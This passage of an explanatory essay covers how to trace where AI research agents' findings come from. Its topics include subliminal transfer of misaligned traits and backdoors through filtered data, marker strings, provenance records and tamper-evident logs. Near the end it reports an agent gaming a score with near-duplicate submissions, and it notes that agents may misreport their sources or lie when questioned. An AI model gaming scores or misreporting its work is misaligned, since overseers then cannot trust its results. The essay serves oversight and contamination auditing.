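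Research logs may soon be added to this material. Wen and colleagues recommend them as training data for future automated researchers because they contain the failures and dead ends that scientists seldom publish. This makes sense for speeding up progress, but a later model's agreement with a logged finding would then be partly repetition. Suppose an agent's report of a finding has a likelihood ratio of 3. After training on logs that present the finding as settled, the agent might report it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. The ratio would then be 1.1, and the report would raise a 10% chance that the finding is true to only 11%.

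The organiser should record which logs and papers each model was trained on, when its training data ended, and when anyone first wrote the finding down. A model whose training data ended before the finding was first written down cannot have learned it in training, so an older model is worth keeping available even if it is a weaker researcher.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that deleting every mention of a finding from the logs may not solve the problem. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on what was left. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

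Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It also passed through written mathematical reasoning that they had filtered to keep only correct and harmless content. Neither people nor language models could reliably find the trait in the data.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this, and the idea behind it is short. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that produced the trait. For a given input, let J describe how the output responds to small changes in the weights, so that the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ. A small training step of size η that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and Δ is

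Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, tends to make the student more like the teacher in other ways too. The argument applies only if both models start from the same weights. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a trait passed between copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5, a model from another company.

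Researchers later disagreed about when the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to a training shortcut called LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Feng and colleagues have since corrected this, though they agree that small add-ons transfer traits best. A student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained on the same 25,800 sequences with all its weights adjusted. But other ordinary ways of restraining training had a similar effect, and adjusting all the weights also transferred the trait when the student had far more data.

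A shared base is also less essential than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo trained thousands of small students and found some transfer between every kind of teacher-student pair they tried. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and how much those students' preference typically rose.

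| Teacher and student | Share of students | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The last column leaves out students that did not beat the comparison group, so it overstates the typical effect. Even so, transfer between different models was clearly above chance, though usually much weaker than transfer between copies.

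Favourite animals are very unlike research findings, but more complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60% after it trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The teacher's own accuracy was 95%. Another student, trained only on numbers, partly acquired a backdoor, answering in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and none with a man's. The results depended heavily on the details of training, and no student matched its teacher.

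None of these experiments tested whether a belief such as "this filter reduces sycophancy" can pass through unrelated data. A general preference for certain methods seems more likely to pass this way, since it resembles the preferences that did transfer. Research logs are also written in ordinary language, which can carry hints that a filter misses. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a preference passed between different model families through filtered answers to everyday questions. Later work attributed this to faint traces of the preference in the text.

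A developer who deletes a finding from the logs removes the most obvious route by which it could spread, but cannot promise that it did not spread another way. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the 2026 *Nature* version of Cloud and colleagues' paper, concludes that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and their training data as well as their behaviour.

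### Exclusion lists and marker strings

An exclusion list names the files or websites that a developer agrees to leave out of training. It works only if the developer follows it, and it has no effect on models that have already finished training. A developer who follows the list can still train on excluded material by accident. If the list identifies a report by its hash, it won't catch a copy with one extra space or a blog post that summarises the report.

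A marker string helps to show whether the exclusion worked. The organiser puts a long random string in every log, and developers can search for it and drop the files that contain it. If a later model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly seen the string in training. The files of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, contain a marker for this purpose. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) nevertheless acknowledges that parts of BIG-bench entered GPT-4's training data by mistake.

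A model may have seen a marker too rarely to recite it. A more sensitive check compares the probability the model assigns to the real marker with the probabilities it assigns to 999 unpublished random strings of the same form. If the model has never seen the marker, the marker has a one in 1,000 chance of getting the highest probability.

A negative result is much weaker evidence, because a developer's software may strip out the marker but keep the rest of the text, or the model may have learned the finding from a paraphrase. A positive result can also mislead if someone has quoted the marker on a web page that doesn't contain the finding. Giving each project its own marker, and never quoting it elsewhere, reduces this risk.

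### A record for one finding

W3C's standard describes provenance in terms of entities, such as files and reports; activities, such as an experiment; and agents, the people or programs responsible. The invented record below uses the notation explained in *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013), with shortened hashes. In it, an AI agent reports that a filter reduces sycophancy.

```
agent(ex:agent4, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent',
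                  ex:model="M-2.1", ex:dataEnds="2026-05-31"])
entity(ex:prompt1,  [ex:sha256="5b0e..."])
entity(ex:test3,    [ex:sha256="c41d..."])
entity(ex:post203,  [ex:claim="Filter F reduces sycophancy"])
entity(ex:result1,  [ex:change="-31%"])
entity(ex:report17, [ex:claim="Filter F reduces sycophancy",
                     ex:sha256="e97a..."])

activity(ex:run88, 2026-11-03T09:00:00, 2026-11-03T15:40:00)
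wasAssociatedWith(ex:run88, ex:agent4, ex:prompt1)
used(ex:run88, ex:test3, 2026-11-03T11:15:00)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:result1, ex:run88, 2026-11-03T13:20:00)
used(ex:run88, ex:post203, 2026-11-03T14:05:00)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:report17, ex:run88, 2026-11-03T15:40:00)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:report17, ex:result1)
```

The agent had its experimental result at 13:20 and read a teammate's post with the same claim at 14:05, so the post cannot have influenced the experiment. A reader who knew only that the agent read the post an hour and a half before finishing its report would suspect copying. The post may still have influenced the decision to report the result, especially if the agent left out other results, so the full record should list every experiment. The reader can also search the teammate's record for the hash of test3. If the hash is there, both findings depend on the same test.

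The software can record most of these lines automatically, but not the last one, because somebody has to judge what the report derives from. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the software recorded, links that a person or model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent declared. They consider the agent's declarations the weakest, since an agent may cite a passage it never used or act on a memory it never mentions. Each link in the record should therefore have a label showing its kind.

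W3C's standard also lets an organiser group the lines into a named "bundle" and record who made it and when. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extend the standard with categories for AI agents, their tools, and each call to a model, including the prompt, response and model settings. They tested the extension on a workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent's decision about one layer affects the next, so a single error can spread to later layers. A false result on a research forum can spread in much the same way.

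### Who should keep and check the records

The agents should not be able to change the records, and ideally neither should the organiser, who may want a finding to look well supported. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, changing an old entry changes every later hash. An organiser who publishes the latest hash each evening can't later rewrite that day's log without being detected. This doesn't help if the software failed to record something.

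Protection of this kind seems to be rare. Wang and colleagues found no mention of it in the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared. Without it, outsiders have to trust whoever holds the log. In the dispute over Navier–Stokes, for example, OpenAI holds both the agents' messages and the records of the training data.

Outside evaluators can check records that a company will not publish if the company lets them see the raw logs instead of a summary by its own staff. The company may need to redact confidential details from what the evaluators publish, but it should have no say over whether they report a failure.

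An evaluator with this access could pick 30 findings at random and trace each one back through the logs. If none had an unrecorded source, as many as about 10% of all findings could still have one, but the check would be far better evidence than the organiser's word.

The evaluator should also test whether the logging works. For example, they could have a test agent read a planted post through several routes, such as a web search, a teammate's file and a memory file, and then check that the log recorded each reading. If the log misses one route, the lack of a log entry is no evidence that a finding didn't spread that way.

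Even an honest and complete log may be too long and obscure to understand. The research group that reran two of its alignment projects found that a run of about 16 hours produced a couple of hundred submissions, and that their jargon grew harder to follow as the run went on. In one project, a researcher who knew the task well concluded that every agent had stayed focused, but one had spent part of its time gaming the score.

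The group caught this by copying an agent's conversation partway through and asking the copy what it was trying to do. The copy openly described submitting near-duplicates in the hope of a lucky score. An agent could lie in such an interview, so its answers are best used to decide which part of the log to read. Checking whether two findings are independent is easier than understanding the whole run, because a program can find where the finding first appears in each agent's context, and a person then needs to read only what came just before it.
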